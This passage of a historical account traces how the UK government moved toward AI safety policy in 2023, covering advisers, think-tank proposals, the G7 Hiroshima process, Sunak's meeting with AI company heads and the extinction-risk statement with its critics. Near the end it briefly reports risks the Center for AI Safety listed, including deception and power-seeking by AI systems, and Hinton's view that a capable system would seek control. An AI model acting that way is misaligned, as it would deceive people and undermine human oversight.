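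The claim is plausible. Rajkumar was in the relevant department at the time and knew far more about frontier AI than the officials around him. But "co-created" could mean that he suggested a summit in May, or that he turned the prime minister's announcement into an agenda over the summer. It is also unclear how a proposal from him would have reached Sunak. Donelan, who had recruited him, went on maternity leave in the month he started, so it would have had to go through Chloe Smith, officials or his own contacts in No 10. No known memo or minute shows this happening.

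### Warner and Phillips

Marc Warner, the chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, was in the small group that drafted the AI Council briefing in April. The government quoted him in its taskforce announcement later that month. He called AI "an epoch-defining technology", said the public and private sectors urgently needed to work together on it, and hoped the taskforce's funding would ensure safe deployment and protect national security. The government quoted him again when it announced the summit in June.

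Government press offices collect supportive quotations like these before publication, so Warner probably knew about both announcements in advance. That suggests he was close to the people preparing them, but it doesn't show what he told them in private. The only recommendations that documents link to him are the AI Council's, which were about national capability.

In 2023 James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had once worked in No 10, was offering his advice publicly from outside. According to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a long investigation for the New Statesman, he was among the first people to answer the January 2020 advertisement by Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. In 2021 Phillips warned a group of MPs that AI models could carry somebody else's politics, and was asked in reply what AI was. *Should we fear AI?*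 (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), a conversation printed in the Spectator in July 2023, introduces him as a former special adviser on science and technology and a lead author of the second Blair–Hague report.

In that report Macon-Cooney and colleagues, including Phillips, criticised the advice ministers had been getting. They wrote that people in the AI industry had privately warned of major risks, while the government's own channels had failed to anticipate where the technology was going. They said official advisers had paid no attention to large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The AI Council's first memo dates from December 2022, which is consistent with this.

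Phillips had worked inside the system, so he was in a position to know. He was also arguing for bringing in different advisers, and he and his co-authors did not name the industry figures or say whom they had warned.

### Private warnings from the companies

Dunn has since reported that Henry de Zoete, who later became Sunak's adviser on AI, went to see Simon Case, the head of the civil service, soon after arriving in Downing Street. De Zoete told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House and admitted that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks they might pose. He then arranged for the British government to receive the same briefing. Dunn adds that Sam Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

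If this is right, Sunak heard about the dangers from people who were building the technology and did not have to learn of them from a newspaper. But the timing is then harder to explain. Dunn dates de Zoete's arrival to 2022, and "early 2023" would most naturally mean before or around the white paper of 29 March. The government would already have received the companies' warnings when it published a policy that barely mentioned existential risk. The warnings may have taken time to have an effect, or may not have reached the officials who were finishing the white paper, but they cannot have been enough on their own to change the policy.

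Dunn was writing three years later, and most of the people he interviewed asked him not to name them, so his dates may be inexact. He says, for example, that Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, about superintelligence "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. One person at the meeting remembered Hinton pointing out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting, and asking what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. The argument sounds like Hinton's, but he didn't say publicly that he had changed his mind about the danger until he left Google in May 2023, so the meeting may have happened later than Dunn implies.

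The same interviews help explain why a few well-connected individuals could have so much influence. Someone who was in No 10 at the time told Dunn that parts of government were in "tense" competition for money, staff and control over AI. For months many of DSIT's civil servants had no office, email address or equipment. Another source complained that senior officials left technical understanding to universities. Some of this is point-scoring between rivals. One source said that the Office for AI, DSIT's AI policy unit, published nothing in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the white paper it had been preparing. Still, a new department in that condition was unlikely to be the main source of expert advice on frontier models, and Sunak had other people to ask.

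### Proposals for international action

Several organisations already wanted Britain to lead internationally on AI before Sunak decided that it should. Blair and Hague had the most developed plan. They argued in February that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that Britain might have only a limited time to use its lead over most other countries to prevent this. Clifford later attributed a very similar thought to Sunak.

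They proposed that Britain, the United States and the European Union form an informal group, called the "T3", to coordinate positions on technology standards. The model was the E3, in which Britain, France and Germany discuss foreign policy without a treaty or a permanent staff. They also wanted Britain to start and lead a multilateral scientific project at the forefront of AI, which they compared to CERN and the International Space Station. The project would aim to make sure that AI developed safely and under democratic control. They also recommended controls on AI exports to authoritarian states and closer oversight of general-purpose systems, including monitoring of the computing power used to train them.

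The paper was much more ambitious than the white paper that followed five weeks later. It argued that Britain was the place for allies to align their approaches because London had both technical and governance expertise, which would also have been an argument for hosting a summit. But it recommended a laboratory and regular meetings of a small group, not a single gathering of world leaders and companies.

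The only explicit call for a summit known from before 7 June came from twelve members of the European Parliament, who published an open letter on 17 April, as The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) reported. All twelve were working on the EU's AI Act, and two of them, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were leading the Parliament's work on it. They shared some of the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's request for a pause but rejected its "more alarmist statements".

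Their letter, headed as a call to action from the European Parliament (2023), asked President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a "high-level global Summit on Artificial Intelligence". Leaders would agree on a first set of principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. American and European officials would settle the agenda beforehand in their regular forum, the Trade and Technology Council. The members also asked AI companies to be more open with regulators and invited undemocratic countries to show restraint.

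The proposal was public, with press coverage well beyond Brussels, seven weeks before Sunak announced his own summit. It did not mention Britain, which belonged to neither the EU nor the Trade and Technology Council. British officials could have taken the idea from it, or seen it as a warning that others might hold the meeting first. It is also possible that nobody in Downing Street noticed the letter. A summit is a fairly obvious idea for a politician to have, and no known British document from April or May refers to the proposal.

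The AI Council gave much vaguer advice on foreign policy that month. It wanted more collaboration with allies, partly to raise Britain's profile and partly to get the most from British investment.

The centre-right think tank Onward went further on 3 May. Its paper *The generative AI revolution* said that finding multilateral solutions to AI safety should be among Britain's highest foreign policy goals, and that Britain should take "a bold leadership role internationally". Onward took the extreme risks seriously, citing the pause letter and a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would pose an existential risk to humanity. It wanted a British framework for evaluating models, which other countries would adopt as a standard. Contrary to the white paper, it also wanted a single regulator, the Office for Foundational Models.

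Onward listed the economic opportunity first. It wanted a national language model, nicknamed "GB GPT", and more computing power to attract AI laboratories to Britain. The paper's published summary does not propose a summit. But Onward, a think tank on the government's side of politics, argued a month before the government announced the summit that Britain could both pursue growth from AI and lead the world on AI safety. Sunak took almost the same position in June. It is unknown whether he or his advisers had read the paper.

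The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford University, says it gave "extensive advice" to British policymakers in 2023. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, it wrote several memos and lent staff to DSIT. The report does not date the memos, so GovAI may have written them in the spring or during preparations for the autumn summit. GovAI wrote its blog post on what the summit should try to achieve in response to the announcement. GovAI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which is relevant to the later charge that advisers linked to effective altruism steered government policy.

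Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works with governments on extreme risks, offered the government a framework for its approach to AI in a briefing paper (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). The paper came out in August, when a summit was already planned, so it is evidence only of what the centre wanted by then. The centre may well have spoken to officials earlier.

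### The second Blair–Hague report

The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* is the report that most resembles the government's new direction, but it was published in June, after Sunak's announcement, too late to have caused the change. Macon-Cooney and colleagues, who wrote it for Blair and Hague, noted approvingly that the prime minister had "begun this conversation already". The web version describes the main task as reorganising the state around AI.

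The paper's central proposal was Sentinel, a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI. Companies would give it access to their models, at first voluntarily and perhaps later by law. Other countries could join, and the hope was that within five years it would act as the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper argued that the regulator would have to do its own research because nobody yet knew how to regulate systems whose abilities even their creators could not predict.

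They also wanted world leaders to sign a statement on the potential and dangers of AI, modelled on the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned about nuclear weapons. Britain, they said, should approach every country about shared principles, including China, whose government would not want uncontrollable AI either. They recommended a new United Nations framework for the most urgent dangers and suggested that governments consider international bans on AI that could copy itself or create biological weapons.

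A simple explanation for the similarities is that ideas about testing laboratories and nuclear-style agencies were circulating widely by May. Hogarth had written about CERN in April, and Altman told the Senate in May that he favoured an international agency. Macon-Cooney and colleagues could also have discussed parts of the report with No 10 in May, while Sunak was making up his mind, since a report of this length takes weeks to write and Phillips still knew people in government. No evidence of such a conversation has surfaced.

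The paper's bluntest recommendations were about who should advise the government. It proposed dissolving the AI Council and moving the Alan Turing Institute out of AI research, because most people who understood the newest systems worked for a few technology companies. It acknowledged the danger in this and called for a code of conduct to limit the influence of company staff seconded to government. Sunak had already invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to Downing Street on 24 May.

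## The G7 in Hiroshima and the Downing Street meeting with AI company heads

A week before the company heads came to Downing Street, Sunak flew to Japan for the G7 summit, held in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. He spoke to reporters on the plane, and several wrote that he sounded more cautious about AI than before.

### Sunak's remarks on the way to Japan

Sunak told the reporters that AI was good for Britain but that the country had to introduce it "safely and securely with guardrails in place", according to UKTN's *AI needs safety ‘guardrails’, says Rishi Sunak* (2023). "Guardrails" became the government's usual word for safety measures and rules on AI, though ministers did not define it. Sunak called his approach "deliberately iterative", meaning the government would revise its rules as the technology changed. The government had promised much the same in its white paper, so Sunak mainly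 changed the emphasis.

The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) called this "a hardening in tone" and gave job losses and disinformation as the dangers. City A.M.'s *How Rishi Sunak is trying to strike a balance on AI regulation* reported that Sunak had admitted Britain might need new regulation, and suggested that he had deliberately chosen a G7 summit to hint at tighter control. Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) added that he had already discussed AI rules with other leaders at a Council of Europe summit that week.

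Sunak cited the Online Safety Bill, which would make social media companies responsible for dealing with harmful material on their services, as evidence that Britain could lead. He said the companies had looked to ministers for guardrails then and would do so again on AI. The bill was an odd precedent because Parliament had not yet passed it, and because it relied on legal duties and fines, whereas Sunak's AI policy relied on guidance from existing regulators.

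He had also spoken about risk earlier than the headlines implied. UKTN quotes him, apparently from a business event a few weeks before, as saying that governments had to balance innovation against "protecting ourselves against risk". UKTN dates that event to May, but the UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), the official register of his meetings with outside organisations, puts it on 24 April, the day he announced £100 million for the taskforce.

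According to the register, Sunak met DeepMind on the same day to discuss "the opportunities and risks of frontier Artificial Intelligence development". This could be when Hassabis gave him the briefing Dunn later reported, on whether AI posed an existential threat. The word "frontier" may have been added later, since the government published the register in the autumn, when its officials routinely used the term. The earlier entries on AI are more commercial. Sunak met the Silicon Valley investor Greylock Partners on 4 April about Britain as a technology centre, and Universal Music on 4 May, partly about AI and the music industry. Between April and June, every outside organisation listed as meeting Sunak about AI was a company or an investor. The register leaves out advisers such as Clifford, but the absence of any university, charity or critic of the industry is still striking.

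Sunak made his remarks before the G7 leaders began their talks, so the talks cannot have changed his tone. Preparing for them might have, since AI was on the agenda and officials brief a prime minister on every item before a summit.

While Sunak was in Japan, one of his ministers, Alex Burghart, met Geoffrey Hinton on 18 May to "discuss AI risks" (Cabinet Office, 2023). This was almost certainly the conversation about superintelligence and Twitter that Dunn placed "shortly after" the launch of ChatGPT, though it took place nearly six months after the launch and less than three weeks after Hinton went public with his concerns. The minister heard the argument directly from Hinton six days before Sunak met the company heads, but no known document shows that Burghart passed it on.

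### What the G7 leaders agreed

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May over a working lunch that lasted about 80 minutes and also covered the world economy and trade, according to the Japanese government's summary in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2023). They agreed that generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, and immersive technologies such as virtual worlds needed governance in line with G7 values. They told their ministers to discuss generative AI promptly under the name "Hiroshima AI process" and report back within the year, according to Swift's Reuters article from the same day, *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*.

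The G7 leaders' joint communiqué, issued on 20 May, covers AI in a single long paragraph that also deals with quantum computing, the metaverse, children's safety online and digital trade. The leaders conceded that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" and saw a need "to immediately take stock" of generative AI. A G7 working group would discuss generative AI in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI. The leaders suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as possible topics.

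The deadline was unclear. In the English text, the leaders asked ministers to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean starting or finishing by then. In the Japanese Cabinet Office's provisional translation, ministers were to create the process within the year, but in its summary of the lunch, they were to report results.

The G7 leaders wanted "interoperability", which means that countries keep different rules but make them compatible enough for a company to work under several at once. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the G7 did not try to harmonise its members' approaches. That suited Britain, which had just rejected the European Union's plan for a single AI law and wanted to keep its lighter system without losing access to foreign markets.

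None of the suggested topics was about weapons, loss of control or extinction. The leaders said in May that technology companies should put safety and security first, but they applied this to digital technology in general and did not single out the few companies with the most powerful models. They referred to "advanced" AI systems, and to foundation models in particular, in a statement on the process published on 30 October, two days before the British summit opened (G7, 2023).

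At his closing press conference, Sunak spoke about AI in a few short sentences, between passages on China and illegal migration (*PM remarks at the G7 Press Conference*). He called AI a new theme of the summit, promised huge benefits, and said that developing it safely would need international cooperation, "something the UK is in a natural position to lead". He divided his speech into economic security and national security, and put AI under economic security.

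The Hiroshima summit therefore helped Sunak to a limited extent, because he could now say that the other large democracies agreed on the need for international work. But the process they had set up was for ministers, covered issues from copyright to disinformation, and was named after Hiroshima. That left room for a separate British effort to lead on the dangers of the most powerful models, though nothing Sunak said in Japan shows that he had a particular event in mind.

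### The joint statement of 24 May

Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the evening of Wednesday 24 May. The night before, Marc Warner's AI company, Faculty, paid for dinner for two of Sunak's political advisers, Liam Booth-Smith and Will Tanner, according to the UK Government's *Number 10 special advisers hospitality, April to June 2023* (2023). The entry lists no topic or other guests, so the dinner may not have been about the meeting, but someone very likely brought it up.

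Tanner also had dinner with Onward on 3 May, the day the think tank published its paper on generative AI. He had run Onward before joining Sunak, so he had other reasons to see its staff. Still, No 10 could easily have heard through him that Onward wanted Britain to lead on AI safety.

On the day of the meeting, the government published a joint statement by Sunak and the three chief executives. It is the best evidence of what all four would publicly endorse, although the government wrote much of it as a report of what Sunak had told the others. It opens with his view that AI was "the defining technology of our time". He argued that AI's success depended on the right guardrails, because the public had to be confident that it was being used safely. This was the white paper's reasoning, and he cited the paper as proof that Britain had already chosen an "agile" response.

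In a joint statement, Sunak and the heads of the three leading AI companies said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This list of risks was new. Eight weeks earlier, the government had discussed existential risk in only one box of a long document and classed it as unlikely. Three days before the meeting, Sunak had been talking about AI as a matter of economic security.

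They said only that they had discussed such threats, not how likely the threats were, how they might come about, or whether everyone in the room believed in them. Some newspapers went further. The Daily Mail wrote that Sunak and the AI bosses had "acknowledged" that AI carried existential risks without effective new regulation, a condition not in the statement.

The joint statement was weak on what the companies would do. It said the participants had discussed "voluntary actions that labs are considering to manage the risks", but the companies did not promise to take these actions, and the public was not told what they were. Eight days earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing and a regulator, but the statement he put his name to in London called for neither. Perhaps Sunak did not want such a call, since the government had just argued against a new regulator, and in any case a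 joint statement can contain only what all the parties accept.

The statement's passage on international work begins with the claim that AI safety would "increasingly be an international endeavour – as agreed at the G7". The G7 leaders had stressed international discussions on AI governance, a broader subject that also includes copyright and transparency. Changing "governance" to "safety" narrowed their agreement to the part Sunak wanted to pursue. He then described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on measures and guardrails. The statement does not record the chief executives agreeing with this description, though they let it appear above a promise to work with his government.

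Sunak and the companies also discussed "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation". The statement does not mention a summit. It refers to British leadership only in the context of the country's existing work "through other international forums", which was also the white paper's plan.

The chief executives did agree to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government's late May statement first gives the purpose as building up British AI capability and improving public services, as in April. It then adds that the taskforce would develop approaches to AI safety, which would inform what other countries did.

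Sunak returned to the economy in his comments after the meeting. Tech Monitor quotes him on growth, better-paid jobs and advances in healthcare and security, with a warning that developers had to proceed "safely and responsibly". Its reporter asked people in the industry what guardrails might mean, and almost all of them gave different answers. A term broad enough to suit them all was useful to the government, which had not yet decided what to do. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, wanted regulators to require transparency about how companies trained and tested their systems, and compared this to the checks on household electrical goods. Heather Dawe of the consultancy UST thought existing laws against discrimination could provide much of the protection needed. Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop thought it was too early for any regulation.

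Emma Wright, a technology lawyer, told Tech Monitor that "agile" probably meant Britain would wait to see what the United States did and then follow closely. That was a sensible reading, since Britain had no plans for an AI law, but it proved wrong about diplomacy when Britain called the summit two weeks later.

### What TIME's sources remembered

The fullest account of the conversation appeared 20 months later in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). It draws on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, who may not have been in the room. The visitors posed for a photograph with Sunak in his private office and then went next door to the cabinet room. Sunak and British officials sat along one side of the table, facing the three chief executives and some of their advisers.

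They began with a polite discussion of what AI could do for the British economy. Then, according to TIME, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. TIME also reports that he asked about the extinction-risk statement, which was published six days later, and invited the three men to the summit, so its account cannot simply be taken as a transcript of that evening.

It is believable that the conversation turned from opportunities to risks, but less so that this surprised the three chief executives. The official register gives the meeting's purpose as "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development", with the risks first, though officials filled in the entry afterwards and may have tidied it up. Even so, Hassabis's company had discussed risks with Sunak a month before, Altman had come almost directly from testifying about them in Washington, and Sunak had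 been talking about guardrails all week. If the guests were surprised, it may have been because a head of government wanted details. The people who described the meeting to a journalist may also have exaggerated the surprise slightly.

TIME reports a more important result: Sunak got each company to agree to give his government access to its latest models before their release, so that the taskforce could test them for dangers. The joint statement contains no such promise, and Sunak did not announce one until June. TIME could still be right, since he may have obtained agreement in principle at the meeting and left his officials to settle the wording with the companies.

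If Sunak did ask for access that evening, his approach had changed considerably since the white paper, which relied on regulators to deal with AI products in their own sectors. Testing a model before release lets a government look for dangers before anyone has built a product on it. The request would also mean that Sunak already saw the taskforce as a body of testers, while his public statement still described it as helping to build British capability. But the evidence for the request is two anonymous recollections, in an article that is unreliable on other details of the same meeting.

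### Pichai and the press reports

On Friday 26 May, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at a government office in Darlington in the north of England. Sky News had reported the planned meeting, but No 10 would not confirm it, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak to meet Google boss for AI threat talks*. Alphabet also owns DeepMind, so Sunak had spoken to two of the group's leaders in three days.

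No 10's account of this meeting is shorter and blander. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), Sunak thanked Pichai for Google's role in British technology, and they discussed opportunities for growth and how to have the right guardrails "whilst driving forward innovation". They also discussed possible industry and international collaboration on safe AI, and agreed to stay in touch. The account does not mention existential threats or a summit. The UK Government's register adds that they discussed Google's investments in Britain. Sunak was in an awkward position for a regulator, because he was asking a company about the rules it should follow while hoping it would invest more in his country, though that does not mean he made any concessions.

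Newspapers reported more ambitious plans. On the day of the Pichai meeting, the Guardian reported that Sunak was seeking an international agreement on AI and tighter rules. The next morning, in the Daily Mail article *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI*, Churchill (2023) reported that Sunak was preparing a rapid overhaul of regulation and believed the white paper was already out of date. Churchill also reported that Sunak and Pichai had discussed an international agency to police AI.

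No official document from that week goes so far. On Wednesday Sunak had presented the white paper as the basis of Britain's approach, and two days later No 10 said that he and Pichai had discussed it among other recent government announcements. The public consultation on it had almost four weeks to run, and the government could hardly say it had lost faith in the policy while asking for people's views on it, so Sunak may well have said so only in private. But Churchill gives no source for the claim about the white paper, and No 10's "possible opportunities for industry and international collaboration" could describe anything from a new agency to an exchange of letters. The promised overhaul did not come quickly either, and when Sunak went to Washington in June he announced a summit but no bill.

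Churchill also reported that unnamed Conservative MPs were pressing Sunak to host an annual international summit on AI, so that Britain would lead efforts to police the technology. The twelve members of the European Parliament who had called in April for a summit wanted Washington and Brussels to convene it, but the Conservative MPs wanted it held in Britain. Churchill's report appeared in a national newspaper eleven days before the summit was announced. He did not say whether Sunak had already decided to host one.

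## The extinction-risk statement and the week that followed

On Tuesday 30 May 2023, three days after the Daily Mail reported that Conservative MPs wanted Britain to host a summit, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about AI. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The Center is a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), arguing that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had then.

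### Why it was one sentence

The statement is 22 words long. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the centre wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular dangers and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The pause letter in March had shown that a specific proposal could put off potential supporters, since neither Altman nor Hinton had backed a pause. Hayward thought a single sentence was perhaps the only thing everyone would sign.

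The centre added a short preamble, though DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it was more than twice as long as the statement. The centre explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Researchers who worried privately about extinction might keep quiet for fear of looking like cranks, each believing they were alone, and a public list of names would show them that others shared their concern. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their fears only in private.

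In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

Roose reports that the centre first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after the false names on the pause letter. Neither Roose nor the centre dates the first approaches, but they must have come before the launch on 30 May. This makes it easier to believe TIME's report that Sunak asked the three chief executives about the statement on 24 May. All three had signed by the launch, so they may already have seen the statement when they met him, and he could have heard about it from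 them or from an adviser. However, TIME's sources may have confused two conversations.

### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed at the launch, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and executives from Microsoft and Google. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind alone. Meta's leaders did not sign, nor did Yann LeCun, who ran its AI research.

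A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from the following day lists dozens of signatories from British universities. They include the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist David Krueger at Cambridge, Michael Osborne and Marina Jirotka at Oxford, Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, and the roboticist Tony Prescott at Sheffield. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two founders of the effective altruism movement, also signed.

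Several other signatories already had some connection with the British government. Ian Hogarth signed as co-author of *State of AI*, about three weeks before Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce. Marc Warner of Faculty also signed, as did James Phillips, who was then working on the second Blair–Hague report, and Angus Mercer and Jess Whittlestone, the two people at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience who dealt most with ministers. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary and a member of the House of Lords, signed too. For ministers who had already heard privately from some of these people, the statement was not wholly independent confirmation of what they had been told.

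The list is also poor evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believed, because the organisers gathered only the names of people who agreed. But it does show that by the end of May a scientist or company head could talk about extinction without much risk to their reputation. That probably mattered more to a prime minister than the exact balance of expert opinion.

### What the sentence left out

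Anyone who signed the statement accepted that AI posed some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserved attention from governments everywhere. The sentence contains no probability, date, explanation of how AI might kill everyone, or proposal for preventing it.

The comparison with nuclear war is about priority, not likelihood. Somebody could think nuclear war far more probable than an AI catastrophe and still want governments to work hard on both. Much of the press missed this. Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023), a round-up of the next day's front pages, quotes the Times as reporting that experts feared AI was "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war or pandemic". The Daily Mail and the i led with the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. (The Guardian, the Telegraph and the Mirror led with a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, so the warning did not have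 the morning to itself.)

At least one signatory did not believe that AI posed a risk of extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, was surprised by the headlines. Two days after the launch, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had paid attention to the comparison and not to the word "extinction". He had taken the sentence to mean that AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. Other signatories may have read it just as loosely, so the 350 names may represent less agreement than they appear to.

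The centre described specific dangers elsewhere on its website. The law firm Ropes & Gray listed some of them in a note to clients that week, including weaponisation, deception and power-seeking by AI systems, and "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at the University of Surrey, told journalists that "the document" was much more nuanced than the headlines and covered issues including the use of drug-discovery software to develop chemical weapons. He seems to have been describing the website material, but the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement.

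### Critics and replies

Mendez Maldonado was one of ten British academics whose comments appeared in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, which the Science Media Centre, a London press office for science, produced for reporters. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath objected that the statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction. He argued that unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination could not kill eight billion people, so anyone who saw a path to extinction ought to describe it. He recalled that senators had twice asked Altman for his worst case and received only a general answer about "significant harm to the world". Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield denied that there was any existential threat or any evidence for one.

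Martyn Thomas of Gresham College put the burden of proof on those who doubted the danger. He asked people to imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. He thought it prudent to treat them as a threat unless we could prove that they would be unable to eliminate us, perhaps by designing deadly viruses and getting somebody to make them. His argument shows that extinction is possible, but governments sensibly ignore many things that nobody has proved impossible, and they need some idea of the odds to decide how much effort to devote to a risk. Cristianini's complaint was therefore fair to the statement itself, but less fair to signatories such as Hinton, who had explained in early May why he thought a capable system would seek control.

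Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds made a case for early diplomacy that was more useful to a government than either of these positions, because a minister could accept it without believing that extinction was close, or even likely. He thought human-level AI was not imminent, because language models could not reliably make complex plans and people still set the models' goals. But he thought the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", since international negotiations on dangers such as disease and nuclear war had taken a long time.

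Other critics were suspicious of the companies. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that the statement's lack of detail appealed to Altman and Amodei because it advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. A columnist in The Independent compared the warning to a burglar lecturing you about your locks. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute argued that if people thought of AI itself as the danger, they would try to hold AI accountable instead of the organisations that built it, just as governments were writing the rules.

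These suspicions help explain why company heads would sign a statement that committed them to nothing, but are much less useful for explaining why Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google, or Rees, who had no AI products to sell, signed it. Even the Independent's columnist called the danger "very real indeed".

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a criticism that is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Schneier quotes them as arguing that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, people should give more weight to the harms AI was already causing and to the power it could give oppressive governments and unscrupulous companies.

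Hendrycks replied in the press release that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before Covid-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He also saw no reason why regulators could not manage "urgent, ongoing harms" at the same time. A week later the Center for AI Safety added in its newsletter that different risks often had the same remedies. Making developers legally liable for harm caused by their systems, for example, would cover everything from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons.

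The reply about shared remedies is only partly right. Liability makes a company pay after the damage, so it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would leave nobody to sue. Testing whether a model can help make weapons would do little for a job applicant rejected by biased software. A government with limited staff would still have to choose what to work on first.

### Sunak's reassurance

Sunak quickly shared the statement on Twitter, commenting, "The government is looking very carefully at this." According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he also spoke to broadcasters on the day of the launch. He said AI "clearly can bring massive benefits to the economy and society", but that people would be worried by reports that it posed an existential risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them.

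Sunak offered reassurance mostly by citing meetings. He mentioned his talks with the company heads the week before, which he now said were partly about what type of regulation would "keep us safe". He had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 and would raise it again with President Biden the following week. He thought Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and other countries. He did not announce a new policy or mention a summit.

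Sunak did not say whether he agreed with the signatories, but he addressed the question himself rather than leaving it to a junior minister, and he did not call the warning far-fetched. The Center for AI Safety quoted his tweet in its newsletter as evidence that policymakers were now paying attention. It recalled that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier.

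### Chloe Smith's roundtable

On Friday 2 June the UK government published *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*, an account of a discussion about AI that Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, had chaired at Downing Street. The account does not give the date of the meeting, which may have taken place before the extinction-risk statement came out.

Sixteen of the twenty people listed came from companies, including Wayve, which develops self-driving cars, Graphcore, which designs AI chips, and BenevolentAI, which uses AI to look for new drugs. Palantir, Faculty, Stability AI and Hugging Face were also represented. Smith brought her AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean. Matt Clifford attended as chairman of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Smith's list included no university researchers, charities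 or trade unions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also missing, though they had met the prime minister nine days before the account appeared.

The discussion reflected who had been invited, covering better access to open datasets, regional centres to connect small companies with researchers, and easier access to capital. The group also talked about AI risks, the guardrails they might require and a larger British role in "global leadership in AI governance". Smith said that Britain had a narrow window to act but had to balance managing the risks against encouraging growth. The officials' account does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

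This offered only a little comfort to the critics who feared that talk of extinction would crowd out everything else. Smith's department was still mainly concerned with growth, and the people most likely to suffer from biased or careless AI had nobody there to represent them. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, one of the guests, and Faculty's chief executive had both signed the statement, so some of the companies evidently saw no conflict between warning about extinction and asking for help to expand.

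### Clifford on television

On Monday 5 June Clifford talked about the statement on TalkTV. He distinguished near-term from long-term risks and called the near-term ones "pretty scary". He said people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyber attacks. He thought the signatories instead had in mind the creation of an intelligence greater than our own, which he compared to a new species.

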